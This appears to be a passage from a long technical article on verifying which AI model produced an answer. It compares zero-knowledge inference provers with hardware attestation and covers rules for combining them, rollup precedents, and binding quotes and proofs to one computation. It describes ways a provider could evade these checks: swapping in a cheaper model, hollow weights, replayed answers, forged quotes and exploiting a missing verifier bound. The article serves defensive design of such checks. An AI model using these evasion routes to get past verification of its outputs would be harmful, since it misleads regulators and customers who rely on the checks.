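FlashProve comes with a fast verifier in C++ and a slow one in Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a mathematical proof). The team used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. It also proved that the Lean verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers.

The Lean proofs do not cover the prover or the C++ verifier, which is the verifier meant for daily use. The evidence for the C++ verifier is that it agreed with the other verifier on every test proof. Anthropic warns that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not describe exactly the same system, and that someone has to read the Lean theorems by hand to confirm that they state what a user would want.

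A mistake in the prover's code cannot make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it can make honest proofs fail or leak the provider's weights, so the provider bears that risk. The customer bears the risk of a mistake in the C++ verifier, which a dishonest provider could exploit. A careful customer could run the C++ program routinely and keep the Lean one for disputed cases. Code this new calls for some care. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* reports Anthropic's statement that its model, Claude, produced the system's improvements by applying tools from the cryptographic literature in novel ways.

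#### Limits

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens of context, much less than a real conversation. Longer contexts take more work to prove because the work for attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones, grows with the square of the number of tokens. Attention makes up about half of the work in Sable's proofs of 16,384 tokens. FlashProve also supports only mixture-of-experts models and does not check random sampling, which most chat services use to choose their words. If a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes for the shorter reply.

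Many companies keep the number, type and size of their models' layers secret, so leaving this architecture visible could deter them. Anthropic left timing leaks out of scope. One plausible route is that the prover reads only the experts that a batch activates, so its running time may depend on which experts those are.

The code is free to use under the Apache 2.0 licence, but Ticong notes that the repository describes it as an unmaintained research artifact, and Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services. However, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes the company's hope that such proofs could help in "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements".

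### How other provers compare

In 2024, zkLLM became the first system to prove a forward pass of a large language model at anything like this scale. It took 803 seconds to prove a pass over 2,048 tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model on an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves whole answers from far smaller models, GPT-2 and the smallest Gemma 3, with 124 and 270 million parameters. A model writes one token after another, which would be awkward to express as equations, so DeepProve proves a single pass over the full text after the answer is complete. That pass shows which token the model would have chosen at every position. DeepProve proves 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3 on ordinary server processors without GPUs, and up to 1,855 when several machines share the work. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

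VerInf is the most direct comparison with FlashProve because Anthropic gives a figure for it on the same model. Infobae reports that VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens. That is more than 5,000 times FlashProve's time per token, though the VerInf figure comes from FlashProve's own team.

When the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, it wrote that people had thought practical zero-knowledge proofs impossible and that it had solved the problem. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* compares that announcement with the company's technical post, which makes more modest claims. Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, with proofs of 4 to 8 MiB that take well under a second to check. It labels these alpha results. It has not named its proof system or published a security analysis, so outsiders can neither repeat the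 measurements nor judge whether the proofs are sound.

Raw speeds are a poor comparison because the models differ so much in size. Solberg divides proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of parameters used per token. The same calculation for DeepProve and Attestable gives the remaining values below.

| Prover | Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Open to inspection |
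|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 billion active parameters | One H100 | 110 | 0.56 | Code and formal proofs |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 41 to 65 | 0.48 to 0.75 | Code; proofs are not zero-knowledge |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 | 53 to 77 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Company's own post only |
| DeepProve | GPT-2; Gemma 3 270M | Server processors | 2.9; 1.4 | About 2,800; 2,600 | Peer-reviewed paper |

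The three GPU systems have similar results, which makes Attestable's numbers plausible but doesn't confirm them. DeepProve ran on CPUs, and small models use hardware less efficiently, so its result doesn't show that its method is thousands of times worse. Solberg, who has a competing product, puts zkLLM at 30.2 on this scale. By that figure, FlashProve, which came two years later, is about 54 times faster, partly because it ran on a better GPU.

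### What a valid proof leaves open

The mathematics guarantees soundness for a protocol on paper, but the verifier runs a program, and a very small difference between the two can let a false proof pass. Solberg forged a proof in which one rescaling step wrapped around the prime, and the verifier rejected it. When he removed a single bound from the prover and the verifier, the same forgery passed. Nobody would notice such an omission in normal use, because honest proofs would still pass. The verifier's code is therefore part of the root of trust, much as a chip's firmware is in attestation, although anyone can read the code and write a second version of it.

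In *Hollow-LLM Attack*, Gong, Liu and Li (2026) showed that a provider can fill a large declared architecture with weights that do only a small model's work, and still produce valid proofs. This would cheat a customer who pays for size, but it doesn't threaten a regulator who examined the weights before recording their commitment, because the proof ties each answer to those weights.

### The case for adding hardware, and the case against

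One reason to combine proofs with attestation is speed. Confidential mode slows a service by a few percent, so a provider can attest to every answer, while an overhead of 72 times restricts proofs to a small part of the traffic. Another reason is that the code implementing a proof protocol can have flaws that the protocol itself does not. A forger who exploits a missing bound in the verifier still lacks the chip's attestation key, and extracting that key does not help anyone forge a proof.

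One counterargument is that proofs will soon be cheap enough to make attestation unnecessary. They may already be cheap enough for audits. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so a regulator could have a thousand answers proved for $64. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, compared full proofs with enclaves and sampling and concluded that full proofs are the right tool for on-demand audits. Faster chips would help, and no one would have to trust them, because a faulty or malicious accelerator cannot make a false statement provable.

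Proving everything is much further off. The overhead relative to serving would have to fall by a factor of about 1,400, from 72 times to the 5% typical of confidential mode. Two more improvements as large as the one from zkLLM to FlashProve would be more than enough, and at the same pace they would take about four years. But part of that improvement came from better GPUs, which also speed up ordinary serving and so don't reduce the relative overhead. Some of the easy gains have also been made already. The largest lookup steps in Sable already use 83 to 88% of the GPU's memory bandwidth, and Xia and colleagues found that speeding up one operation tends to move the bottleneck to another. Further progress will probably depend on better protocols, which are hard to forecast.

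Even if proofs required no extra computation, they would not replace everything the hardware does. A customer who wants to keep a prompt from the provider would still need an enclave or multiparty computation, and a flaw in the verifier's code would be just as dangerous as it is now.

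## Rules for combining two kinds of evidence

A verifier who asks for both attestation and proofs needs a combination rule, which turns the two results into one decision to accept or reject. Writers who compare the two often treat them as alternatives. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents the choice as a matter of policy for an American bank supervisor who wants evidence that a lending model treats groups of applicants alike. That supervisor could ask for both. The paper's proofs cover 32,768 mortgage applications in 32 batches, at under four seconds a batch, so producing them alongside an attested run would add about two minutes.

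### What it means not to trust the chip alone

Both kinds of evidence rest on assumptions outside the verifier's control. For an attestation quote, these are that nobody has extracted an attestation key, that the chip's maker is honest, and that the measured program does what its reviewers think it does. For a proof, they are that the protocol is sound and that the code for checking proofs has no exploitable flaw. The verifier no longer trusts the chip alone, or anything else alone, if a prover can get a false claim accepted only when at least two of these assumptions fail.

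A verifier who checks only a quote doesn't meet this definition, because a stolen key is a breaking set by itself. Also requiring a proof about the same $W$, $x$ and $y$ as the quote brings the verifier much closer, because a prover with a stolen key still needs a flaw on the proof side.

The result depends on how complete the list is. Suppose a customer takes both the approved measurement $m$ and the approved commitment $c$ from one page on a regulator's website. An intruder who edits that page can replace both values, so the page is a breaking set with one member. The same is true of any person or group that can change the combination rule.

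### Three rules and some invented numbers

Suppose a dishonest prover can forge an attestation with probability 0.10 and can exploit a flaw in the proof software with probability 0.05. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If both pieces of evidence must pass and the two failures are independent, a false claim gets through with probability

$$0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.005$$

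If either piece of evidence suffices, the prover needs to defeat only one check. The probability that it can defeat at least one is then $0.10 + 0.05 - 0.005 = 0.145$, which is higher than for either check alone.

The figure of 0.005 is the chance that this prover can defeat both checks. It doesn't mean that one false answer in 200 gets through. A prover who can defeat both checks once can do it for every answer, so asking for more answers doesn't reduce the risk.

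Independence is the weakest part of this calculation. A common cause is one fault that defeats two safeguards at once, such as the edited web page. Another would be a single team that writes both the enclave's program and the program that the proof covers, and misreads the model's specification in the same way both times. Suppose the common causes together have probability 0.02, already counted within the 0.10 and the 0.05. If no common cause occurs, the separate chances of failure are 0.08/0.98 and 0.03/0.98, and a false claim gets through with probability

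$$0.02 + 0.98 \times \frac{0.08}{0.98} \times \frac{0.03}{0.98} \approx 0.022$$

This is more than four times the earlier result, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. Halving the chance of a forged attestation would lower the result only from 0.022 to 0.021. As long as the common cause remains, no improvement to either check can bring the result below 0.02, so money is better spent on separating the two checks.

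Now add a third check that also fails with probability 0.10, and accept a claim if any two of the three pass. With independent failures, the probability of a false acceptance is

$$0.10\cdot 0.05 + 0.10\cdot 0.10 + 0.05\cdot 0.10 - 2\,(0.10\cdot 0.05\cdot 0.10) = 0.019$$

The subtraction corrects for the case in which all three fail, which the first three terms count three times. Adding a check makes deception almost four times as likely as under "both must pass", because the prover can choose among three pairs. Requiring all three checks to pass would have lowered the probability to 0.0005. If the third check is an enclave from another maker, assuming independence is also optimistic, since one kind of physical attack has worked against both Intel and AMD hardware.

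The third check improves the treatment of honest provers. An honest prover may have no acceptable quote because the chipmaker has just revoked its firmware version, or no proof because the text is longer than the proof system can handle. The comparison below assumes that an honest prover has a 0.01 chance of lacking an acceptable quote, a 0.03 chance of lacking a proof and a 0.02 chance of not passing the third check. These figures are again invented, and the comparison treats the three events as independent.

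| Rule | False acceptance, independent failures | False acceptance, common cause of 0.02 | Wrongful rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote alone | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Proof alone | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Both must pass | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.040 |
| Either suffices | 0.145 | 0.128 | 0.0003 |
| Two of three | 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

(In the "two of three" row, the common cause defeats all three checks.)

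If a rule accepts a claim when $k$ of $n$ checks pass, a dishonest prover has to defeat $k$ checks, and an honest prover is blocked only when at least $n-k+1$ are unavailable. Two checks cannot protect against both problems, because the rule would have to reject a claim that only one check supports in case the check is unsound, but accept the same claim in case the other check is unavailable. The smallest rule that tolerates one fault of each kind requires two of three checks to pass.

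The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With the invented numbers, changing from "two of three" to "both must pass" lowers false acceptance by 0.014 and raises wrongful rejection by about 0.039. The stricter rule is worth using if the harm from a false acceptance, weighted by the chance that the prover is cheating, is at least 2.8 times the harm from a wrongful rejection, weighted by the chance that the prover is honest. A regulator checking whether a company has run a forbidden model would probably choose the stricter rule, but a customer who only loses an answer when a check is unavailable might not.

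### Robust combiners

Cryptographers have a theory of how to combine two schemes when one of them may be broken. *On Robust Combiners for Oblivious Transfer and Other Primitives* (Harnik, Kilian and colleagues, 2005) defines a $(k,n)$-robust combiner as a construction that takes $n$ candidate schemes for a task and produces one that performs the task securely if at least $k$ of the candidates do.

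Some combiners are very simple. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Given two candidates $f_A$ and $f_B$, one can apply them to separate inputs and join the outputs:

$$F(x,y) = f_A(x)\,|\,f_B(y)$$

Anyone who could reverse $F$ could reverse both candidates, so $F$ is one-way if either candidate is. Similarly, under the "both must pass" rule, the combined check is sound if at least one of the two checks is.

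Harnik and colleagues treat a scheme's security separately from its functionality, because a bad candidate may be insecure or may not work. For a verifier of AI, the corresponding properties are soundness and completeness. Requiring both checks to pass is sound if at least one check is sound, but complete only if both are complete, so this rule is a $(1,2)$ combiner for soundness only.

The paper suggests that each party test the candidate's functionality in advance by running it $n^2$ times on random inputs and rejecting it if it ever fails. A candidate that passes almost certainly works at least a fraction $1 - 1/n$ of the time. A provider could test completeness this way before it promises to prove its answers. Soundness is harder to test because honest examples don't exercise it, as Solberg's missing bound showed.

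Combining is harder when both parties have something to hide. In oblivious transfer, a sender holds two messages and a receiver obtains one of them. The sender doesn't learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the other. Many protocols for multiparty computation are built from this operation. Harnik and colleagues proved that a broad class of methods, which includes most known combiners, cannot build a secure oblivious transfer protocol from two candidates when only one is secure. They also gave an efficient method that works with three candidates if two are secure.

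An older result gives some intuition for this. A transfer that fails to protect the sender with probability $p$ and the receiver with probability $q$ can be strengthened into a secure one only if $p + q < 1$. Picking one of two candidates at random gives $p = q = 1/2$, which just misses this condition, while picking one of three gives $p = q = 1/3$, which meets it. Harnik and colleagues caution that the older impossibility result assumes the two kinds of failure are uncorrelated, which doesn't hold for combiners, so they needed a separate proof. A designer of AI verification therefore can't treat a second, independently built MPC system as a simple backup for the first, the way a proof can back up an attestation quote.

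### An enclave as a second factor

Much of the practical debate about these rules took place among rollup developers. A rollup is a blockchain that processes its users' transactions away from Ethereum and reports the result to a program on Ethereum, called a contract, which holds the users' money. Rerunning every transaction on Ethereum would defeat the purpose, so the contract has to check evidence from a prover, much as an AI customer does. If the contract accepts a false report, the prover can withdraw other people's money. In a zero-knowledge rollup, the evidence is a zkSNARK.

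The Ethereum researcher Justin Drake thought the first such rollups were too complex to be free of soundness bugs. In *2FA zk-rollups using SGX*, he proposed requiring an enclave's signature as a second factor. A program in an SGX enclave generates a signing key, and a quote shows that the key belongs to that program. After this one-time registration, the enclave processes the same transactions as the SNARK prover and signs the state before, the state after and the block they came from. The contract updates its record only if both the SNARK and the signature are valid.

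Drake called this rule a strict improvement in safety because it accepts nothing that the SNARK alone would reject. It adds little delay, since the enclave finishes before the SNARK does. The possible downside is wrongful rejection, for example if Intel refused to attest to the rollup's enclaves. Drake proposed registering hundreds of enclaves before launch, because keys that are already registered keep working without Intel. The rollup's governing body could also remove the second factor, or the contract could drop it automatically after a fixed time. These options keep the service running, but the ability to remove the check gives an attacker another target.

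One participant in the discussion objected that a second check could delay the discovery of flaws. When a SNARK alone guards a small amount of money, someone who finds a flaw has a reason to exploit it at once, and the theft exposes the flaw before much is at stake. With a second check, the flaw alone isn't enough to steal the money, so it stays hidden while the sum grows, until somebody can defeat both checks. Drake replied that the project could offer a bounty for breaking either check alone, rising by, say, 10 ETH a day. AI verification needs a similar bounty even more, because substituting a cheaper model leaves no missing money for anyone to notice.

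### Secrecy follows the opposite logic

Drake could say that adding the enclave has no downside partly because the rollup's transactions are public, so the enclave handles no secrets. Another participant in *2FA zk-rollups using SGX* pointed out that extra implementations help protect correctness, because an attacker has to compromise all of them, but may weaken secrecy, because compromising one can be enough.

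Suppose an enclave and a separate proving machine both receive a customer's prompt $x$ in plaintext. If the enclave leaks it with probability 0.10 and the proving machine with probability 0.05, independently, the prompt leaks with probability $1 - 0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.145$. The "either suffices" rule applies here because a leak from either machine exposes the prompt, whichever rule the verifier uses for correctness. Adding a third checker that leaks with probability 0.10 would raise the probability of a leak to 0.23, even though it makes the service more reliable.

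Adding a proof to a confidential AI service can weaken the customer's privacy. The prover needs the prompt $x$ in the clear, so the provider must either run the prover inside the enclave or send the prompt to a second machine. The weights $W$ are usually less affected, because the provider owns them and already has them on many servers. A second protection helps secrecy only if it encloses the first, so that someone who breaks one layer still finds encrypted data or incomplete shares. *SGX as 2FA for FHE/MPC* proposes such layering for multiparty computation and computation on encrypted data.

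### Buterin's two of three

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed a two-of-three rule for rollups in *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* in March 2025. The three checks are a zero-knowledge proof, an enclave's signature and an optimistic check, in which a claim stands unless someone shows within a set period that it is false. If the proof and the signature both support a claim, the contract accepts it at once. If only one does, the contract waits seven days and accepts the claim only if the optimistic check also clearly favours it.

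Buterin derived this arrangement by dividing three votes among the checks and requiring two to accept a claim. He also considered giving votes to a security council, a group of people who can change the system in an emergency. The zero-knowledge proof has $z$ votes, the enclave has $e$, the optimistic check has $o$ and the council has $s$. He wanted fast acceptance in the normal case, and only the proof and the enclave are fast, so $z + e \ge 2$. He did not want the enclave and the council to be able to push through a claim by themselves, so $e + s < 2$. He also did not want to rely on zero-knowledge software alone, so $z < 2$. Since votes are whole numbers, $z = 1$, $e = 1$ and $s = 0$, which leaves $o = 1$. The council can still update the enclave's program immediately, but must wait 30 days before changing either of the other two checks.

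Buterin decided against using two zero-knowledge systems because such systems share code, so one bug may affect several of them, and because an attacker who finds a flaw in one can keep it secret while looking for a flaw in the other. Yet he thought a second zero-knowledge system acceptable as part of the optimistic check, where a challenger would use it to prove the true result. A false claim then gets through only if the first system is unsound and the second is incomplete, meaning that it can't prove something true. He judged this much less likely than two soundness failures. It may still be more likely than it looks, because an attacker could try to cause the second failure. Buterin mentions that some blocks contain so much hard-to-prove computation that a prover cannot handle them, and an attacker could try to create such a block.

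An AI company could not adopt this scheme unchanged. Anyone can recompute a rollup's transactions because they are public, but only the provider and those it has given a copy can rerun a closed model. The optimistic check would therefore need a challenger with access to $W$, such as a regulator or an appointed auditor. The seven-day wait works for rollups because the contract can hold the money that long. A customer has usually acted on an AI's answer by then, although a quarterly compliance report could wait.

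### What happened in use

Base, Coinbase's rollup, adopted a version of this design in May 2026. According to Base's *Proof System*, an enclave normally makes the first claim, and anyone may then submit a zero-knowledge proof that supports or disputes it. Either kind of evidence can finalise a claim alone, but the wait falls from seven days to one if both agree, according to Succinct's *Base Adds ZK Proofs to Base Azul with SP1*. If they disagree, the zero-knowledge proof prevails. The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization* adds that contradictory proofs automatically disable the prover involved.

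Base's rule is therefore "either suffices" with a week to object. This protects against a forged quote only if somebody can produce a disputing proof in time. *Hardcoded 10 block ZK witness interval makes 30 block challenge proofs unverifiable*, a bug report on Immunefi, a platform that pays for such findings, claimed that Base's own software could not. It describes a prover that reported intermediate results every 10 blocks to a contract that expected them every 30. The contract would have rejected every disputing proof from this software, so a false claim from an enclave could have stood after the week ended. This completeness failure would have been only a nuisance under "both must pass", but it threatened safety under Base's rule.

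*ZK proof executor uses wrong Azul precompile semantics*, another report on the same platform, describes a flaw in the program that the proof covered. The program allowed an operation that Base's ordinary nodes reject, so a valid proof could establish a result that was wrong under Base's rules. Zero-knowledge proofs override enclaves on Base, so the wrong result would have stood even if the enclave had made a correct claim. Proofs about an integer version of an AI model carry the same risk.

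Taiko, another rollup, lost about $1.7 million on 22 June 2026. Its rule required two proofs, but neither had to be a zero-knowledge proof. That May, L2BEAT, a site that tracks rollups, wrote that one proof had to come from an SGX enclave running Geth, a widely used Ethereum program. The other could be a zero-knowledge proof or come from a second SGX enclave running Reth, which does the same job but was written by different developers. Two SGX proofs protected Taiko against a bug in Geth or Reth, but not against a failure of attestation.

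Attestation then failed, though not because of a flaw in Intel's chips. BlockSec's *~$4.1M Lost* (2026) traces the theft to two mistakes. Taiko's developers had left a key for signing their enclave software in a public code repository, and the contract that checked quotes did not reject enclaves in debug mode, whose memory the machine's owner can read. The attacker registered such an enclave as a genuine prover and used it to report transfers that never happened. BlockSec describes no forged zero-knowledge proof, which suggests that the attacker used an all-SGX pair. If so, the faulty attestation check was a common cause of failure for both proofs, and requiring a second one added no protection.

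Taiko halted the chain, and L2BEAT's *Taiko Alethia* records a gap of seven and a half days in the chain's reports to Ethereum. Since 3 August, at least one of the two proofs must be a zero-knowledge proof. The contract now accepts an SGX proof paired with a zero-knowledge proof from SP1 or RISC Zero, or one proof from each of those two systems. An attestation failure alone is no longer enough to allow a theft. However, four of the five members of Taiko's security council can replace the contracts immediately, so the council can still override both kinds of evidence, which Buterin's second condition was meant to rule out.

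### A proof that a valid quote exists

Some systems join the two methods differently, by proving a statement about the quote itself:

$$\text{the prover knows a quote } Q \text{ with a valid signature, measurement } m \text{ and user data } d$$

Checking a zero-knowledge proof that a quote is valid, instead of checking the quote directly, can save a good deal of space and computation. A participant in the discussion *2FA zk-rollups using SGX* counted 20,194 bytes for one Intel quote and the data needed to check it, with 4,730 bytes for the quote and the rest for certificates, revocation lists and version data. A Taiko developer in the same discussion estimated that checking a quote on Ethereum takes one to two million gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. Buterin puts checking a zero-knowledge proof at about 500,000 gas. The proof can also hide details such as the chip's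 identifier.

Wrapping a quote in a cryptographic proof makes the hardware evidence more compact but slightly weaker. A quote forged with a stolen attestation key also makes the proven statement true, so an honest run of the proof software will prove it. The stolen key is therefore still a breaking set by itself. A flaw in the proof software is now another one, because a prover who can exploit it doesn't need a quote at all. With the invented numbers, a false claim about the model gets through with probability 0.145, compared with 0.10 for an ordinary quote.

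In a related case from Drake's discussion, one participant suggested saving fees by checking the enclave's quote inside the rollup, as one of the transactions that the SNARK covers. Another replied that anyone who could fake the SNARK could then also fake the quote check. The contract would still receive both a SNARK and a signature, but an attacker who broke the SNARK could register any signing key. The probability of a false acceptance would be 0.05, the same as with no enclave.

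To get the benefit of two factors, the verifier needs a proof that $y = f(W,x)$ and, separately, evidence from the chip. The quote can still be compressed if the proof about the quote and the proof about the model use unrelated software, since a flaw in shared software would defeat both.

Compression also removes information a verifier might need. If the proof hides the chip's identifier, a verifier who keeps records cannot spot a chip that attests to too much work, unless the proof reveals a fixed pseudonym for each chip. The proof must also reveal which revocation list the prover used, and the verifier must require a recent one. Otherwise a prover can choose a list from before the maker revoked the chip's key.

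## Making the attestation and the proof refer to the same computation

Having both an attestation quote and a proof helps a verifier only if they cover the same weights, prompt and answer. If a provider sends a customer a genuine quote for the customer's request and a valid proof for someone else's, each passes its own check, but the customer is no better protected than with the quote alone.

### A joint protocol

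In the running example, the regulator has examined the weights $W$ and published two values: the commitment $c$, and the measurement $m$ of an enclave program that it has reviewed. A request then goes through these steps:

1. When the enclave starts, it loads $W$ and the random bits $r$, computes $\mathrm{Com}(W; r)$ and keeps the result, $c$.
2. The customer sends the prompt $x$ and a fresh nonce $n$.
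3. The enclave runs the model and obtains the answer $y$. If the service chooses words at random, the enclave derives the random numbers from $n$.
4. The enclave computes $d = H(c, x, y, n)$, puts $d$ in the quote's 64-byte field, and returns $y$ with the quote.
5. The provider makes a proof with $c$, $x$, $y$ and $n$ as public inputs. It proves that it knows $W$ and $r$ such that $c = \mathrm{Com}(W; r)$ and $y = f(W, x, n)$.
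6. The verifier confirms that $c$ and $m$ are the regulator's values and that $n$ is the nonce the customer sent. It checks the proof against $(c, x, y, n)$, hashes the same four values, and compares the result with the $d$ in the quote, whose signature it also checks.

To pass off an answer $y'$ from a cheaper model, the provider needs a quote containing $H(c, x, y', n)$. A genuine enclave running the reviewed program won't produce that quote, so the provider has to forge it. The provider also needs a proof of the false statement $y' = f(W, x, n)$, so it has to exploit a flaw in the proof software.

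The nonce protects the proof even if $f$ does not use it. The prover's random challenges come from a hash that includes $n$, so a verifier with a different nonce computes different challenges, and the proof fails.

The hash also needs to reflect where the prompt ends and the answer begins. If the enclave joined the two without marking the boundary, the prompt "ab" with the answer "c" would give the same hash as the prompt "a" with the answer "bc". A provider could then present the end of a customer's prompt as the start of the model's answer. Song's design prevents this by putting the length of each field before its contents. The enclave should also hash token IDs rather than text, because the proof is about tokens and several token sequences can spell the same text.

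### What each missing link allows

Suppose the enclave signs $H(x, y, n)$, leaving out $c$. Because the measurement covers only a generic loader, a genuine enclave can load a cheaper model, answer with it and issue a valid quote. A sound proof would still expose the substitution, because $y$ is not the output of $W$ on $x$. But the quote no longer protects the customer against a change of model, so the provider could substitute one by exploiting a flaw in the proof software alone.

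If the hash omits $y$, the provider can run the approved model in the enclave, discard the answer and send a different one. If it omits $x$, the enclave may have answered a shortened prompt, which takes less compute to process. In both cases the verifier again depends on the proof alone.

Gaps in the proof's statement have the opposite effect. If the prompt is a secret input to the proof, the proof shows only that the model outputs $y$ for some prompt, and "Repeat the following sentence" followed by $y$ would often produce it. A provider with a stolen attestation key could then pass off almost any answer as genuine. A hidden system prompt allows the same attack, so Song has the provider commit to its hidden prompts and sampling rule together with the weights.

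Without the nonce, a provider can cheat without stealing a key or exploiting a flaw in the proof software. If the regulator sends the same test prompts every month, the provider can answer them once with the approved model, store the answers with their quotes and proofs, and keep returning these genuine but old results after switching to another model. If the regulator sends one prompt a thousand times to estimate how often the model gives a dangerous answer, the provider could return the same harmless answer each time. If the random numbers come from $n$, each request requires its own answer. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) present a design for evaluating models inside enclaves. They leave replay prevention out of their published protocols but say that a real implementation needs it.

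### Two commitments in different formats

Step 1 assumes that the enclave computes the same $c$ that the proof uses, but using two different values may be more convenient. Help Net Security reported that FlashProve's commitment takes about 39 minutes to compute, so an ordinary hash of the weights file is more practical for an enclave that restarts often. The quote then contains $h = H(W)$, where $W$ usually holds floating-point numbers, and the proof contains a commitment $c$ to a copy of $W$ converted to integers.

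Nobody can tell from $h$ and $c$ alone whether they belong to the same model. If the verifier has no independent record of $c$, a provider with a stolen key can sign the approved $h$ and then give a valid proof for an answer from a cheaper model with its own commitment $c'$. Both checks pass, even though the proof software has no flaw.

Somebody therefore has to establish that the two values match, and there are at least three ways to do it. One is for a regulator with access to $W$ and $r$ to run the conversion itself and publish $h$ and $c$ as a pair. This works if the conversion always gives the same result, as it does in the program Solberg wrote for Sable. It requires little additional trust, because the verifier already relies on the regulator to identify the approved model.

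An enclave can also do the conversion and sign both values. Schnabl and colleagues use this method for compressed models. The enclave loads the original model, compresses it, and attests to the hashes of both versions. This suits a provider who won't show $W$ to anyone. But the link then depends on attestation, so someone with a stolen key can forge the link as well as the quotes, and the proof no longer provides independent protection.

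The remaining option is to prove that $h$ and $c$ come from the same weights. The prover must then express the hashing of the whole file as equations. Solberg measured 2.8 microseconds for each 64-byte step of a common hash function, BLAKE3. At that rate, a model with 32 billion 16-bit weights would take about 50 minutes. The prover would also have to prove the conversion and commit to the intermediate values, and Solberg has not measured how long the commitment takes. The total time seems acceptable for something a provider does once per model.

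### Why honest answers can fail an integer proof

Even when $h$ and $c$ match, the floating-point model and its integer copy can give different answers. One reason is that the order of addition can change a floating-point sum. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1000 + 4 to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010. GPUs add thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the software and on how many requests they process together, so even the same floating-point model can give slightly different scores from one run to the next. Converting the weights and activations to integers introduces further rounding.

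Most of these differences don't change the text the model produces. But when two candidate words have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher. The chosen word then becomes part of the input for the next word, so the rest of the answer may differ completely.

FlashProve's developers compared each token in 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the token that the integer model ranked highest. None of the replies matched at every position, according to Ticong, who describes the test from FlashProve's technical documentation. The developers scored the replies without running the full cryptographic verification.

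The result fits another figure from FlashProve's developers. Solberg cites their finding that on two sets of text, the integer model's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If each position matched independently with probability 0.932, a reply of 100 tokens would match throughout with probability

$$0.932^{100} \approx 0.0009$$

The expected number of complete matches among 192 such replies is 0.17. This is only a plausibility check, because positions are not independent and models tend to assign higher probability to text they generated.

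Since none of the 192 replies matched, we can also be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.6% of such replies would pass. A service that ran in floating point and required both a quote and FlashProve's strict check would therefore reject nearly all of its honest answers. Ticong notes that such a failed match is not evidence that a provider substituted another model.

Occasional proof failures are also a problem, since whether an answer can be proved depends on numbers inside the model that the provider wants to keep secret. Song argues that any failure rate above zero leaks information about those numbers, because an observer can record which answers come without a proof.

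The attested and proved computations can also differ in their random sampling. Suppose the model gives three words the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the service draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.5 selects the first word, one between 0.5 and 0.8 the second, and a higher one the third. A provider that can choose the number can therefore choose the word. To prevent this, Solberg derives the number from the customer's nonce and includes the selection in the proof. Floating-point errors can still shift the boundary at 0.8, so a draw very close to it can select either the second or the third word.

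### Serving the integer version

The simplest remedy is for the enclave to run the integer model that the proof covers. Integer sums are the same in any order, so the enclave and a separate proving machine obtain the same $y$, and any mismatch means that something went wrong. Solberg built a serving program for this and compared it with two floating-point versions of Qwen2.5-32B on one GPU, using 4,096-token prompts. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better.

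| Version | Tokens per second, one request | Tokens per second, 32 requests | Wait for first tokens, 32 requests | Perplexity compared with 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer | 27.5 | 428.5 | 38.8 s | 8.3% higher |
| 8-bit floating point | 25.3 | 542.0 | 14.6 s | 0.7% higher |
| 16-bit floating point | 21.0 | 269.7 | 23.2 s | – |

(The 16-bit weights left too little memory for 32 requests, so the GPU ran about 19 at a time.)

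The integer version is as fast as the 8-bit one for a single request but about a fifth slower under load. It takes 2.7 times as long to process prompts, partly because the new program is less optimized. The loss in quality may matter more to a provider. The integer and 16-bit models rank the same word first at only 86.3% of positions. But the integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, so much of the disagreement may be over words that matter little to the answer.

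The integer model can also be undefined for an input that pushes an intermediate value out of range. Solberg found no such input in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause trouble. Someone who knows the weights could still search for one, and a server could then refuse to answer it. The customer can check the refusal by running the model if the weights are open. Otherwise, the enclave could sign a statement that the calculation failed.

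Serving the integer version means the regulator must evaluate that version, because test results for the floating-point original do not automatically carry over. If the regulator does so, the model it approved, the model in the enclave and the model in the proof are all the same function.

### Making floating point repeatable

A provider could instead keep floating point and fix the order of every addition. Engineers have written GPU programs that do this, though they run more slowly. If the enclave's measurement covers these programs, the quote also identifies the order. An auditor with the weights and the same type of GPU can then rerun a request and expect exactly the same answer.

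Repeatable arithmetic does not give the verifier a proof, however. The prover would still have to express every floating-point rounding as equations, in the order that the GPU used. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that earlier proof systems cover finite-field versions of the computation rather than the 16-bit computation itself. A proof of the exact computation would also tie the provider to one way of running the model, and every change to the GPU software would require a new statement to prove. Repeatable arithmetic mainly helps a verifier who can rerun the model, which a customer of a closed model cannot do.

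### Accepting a tolerance

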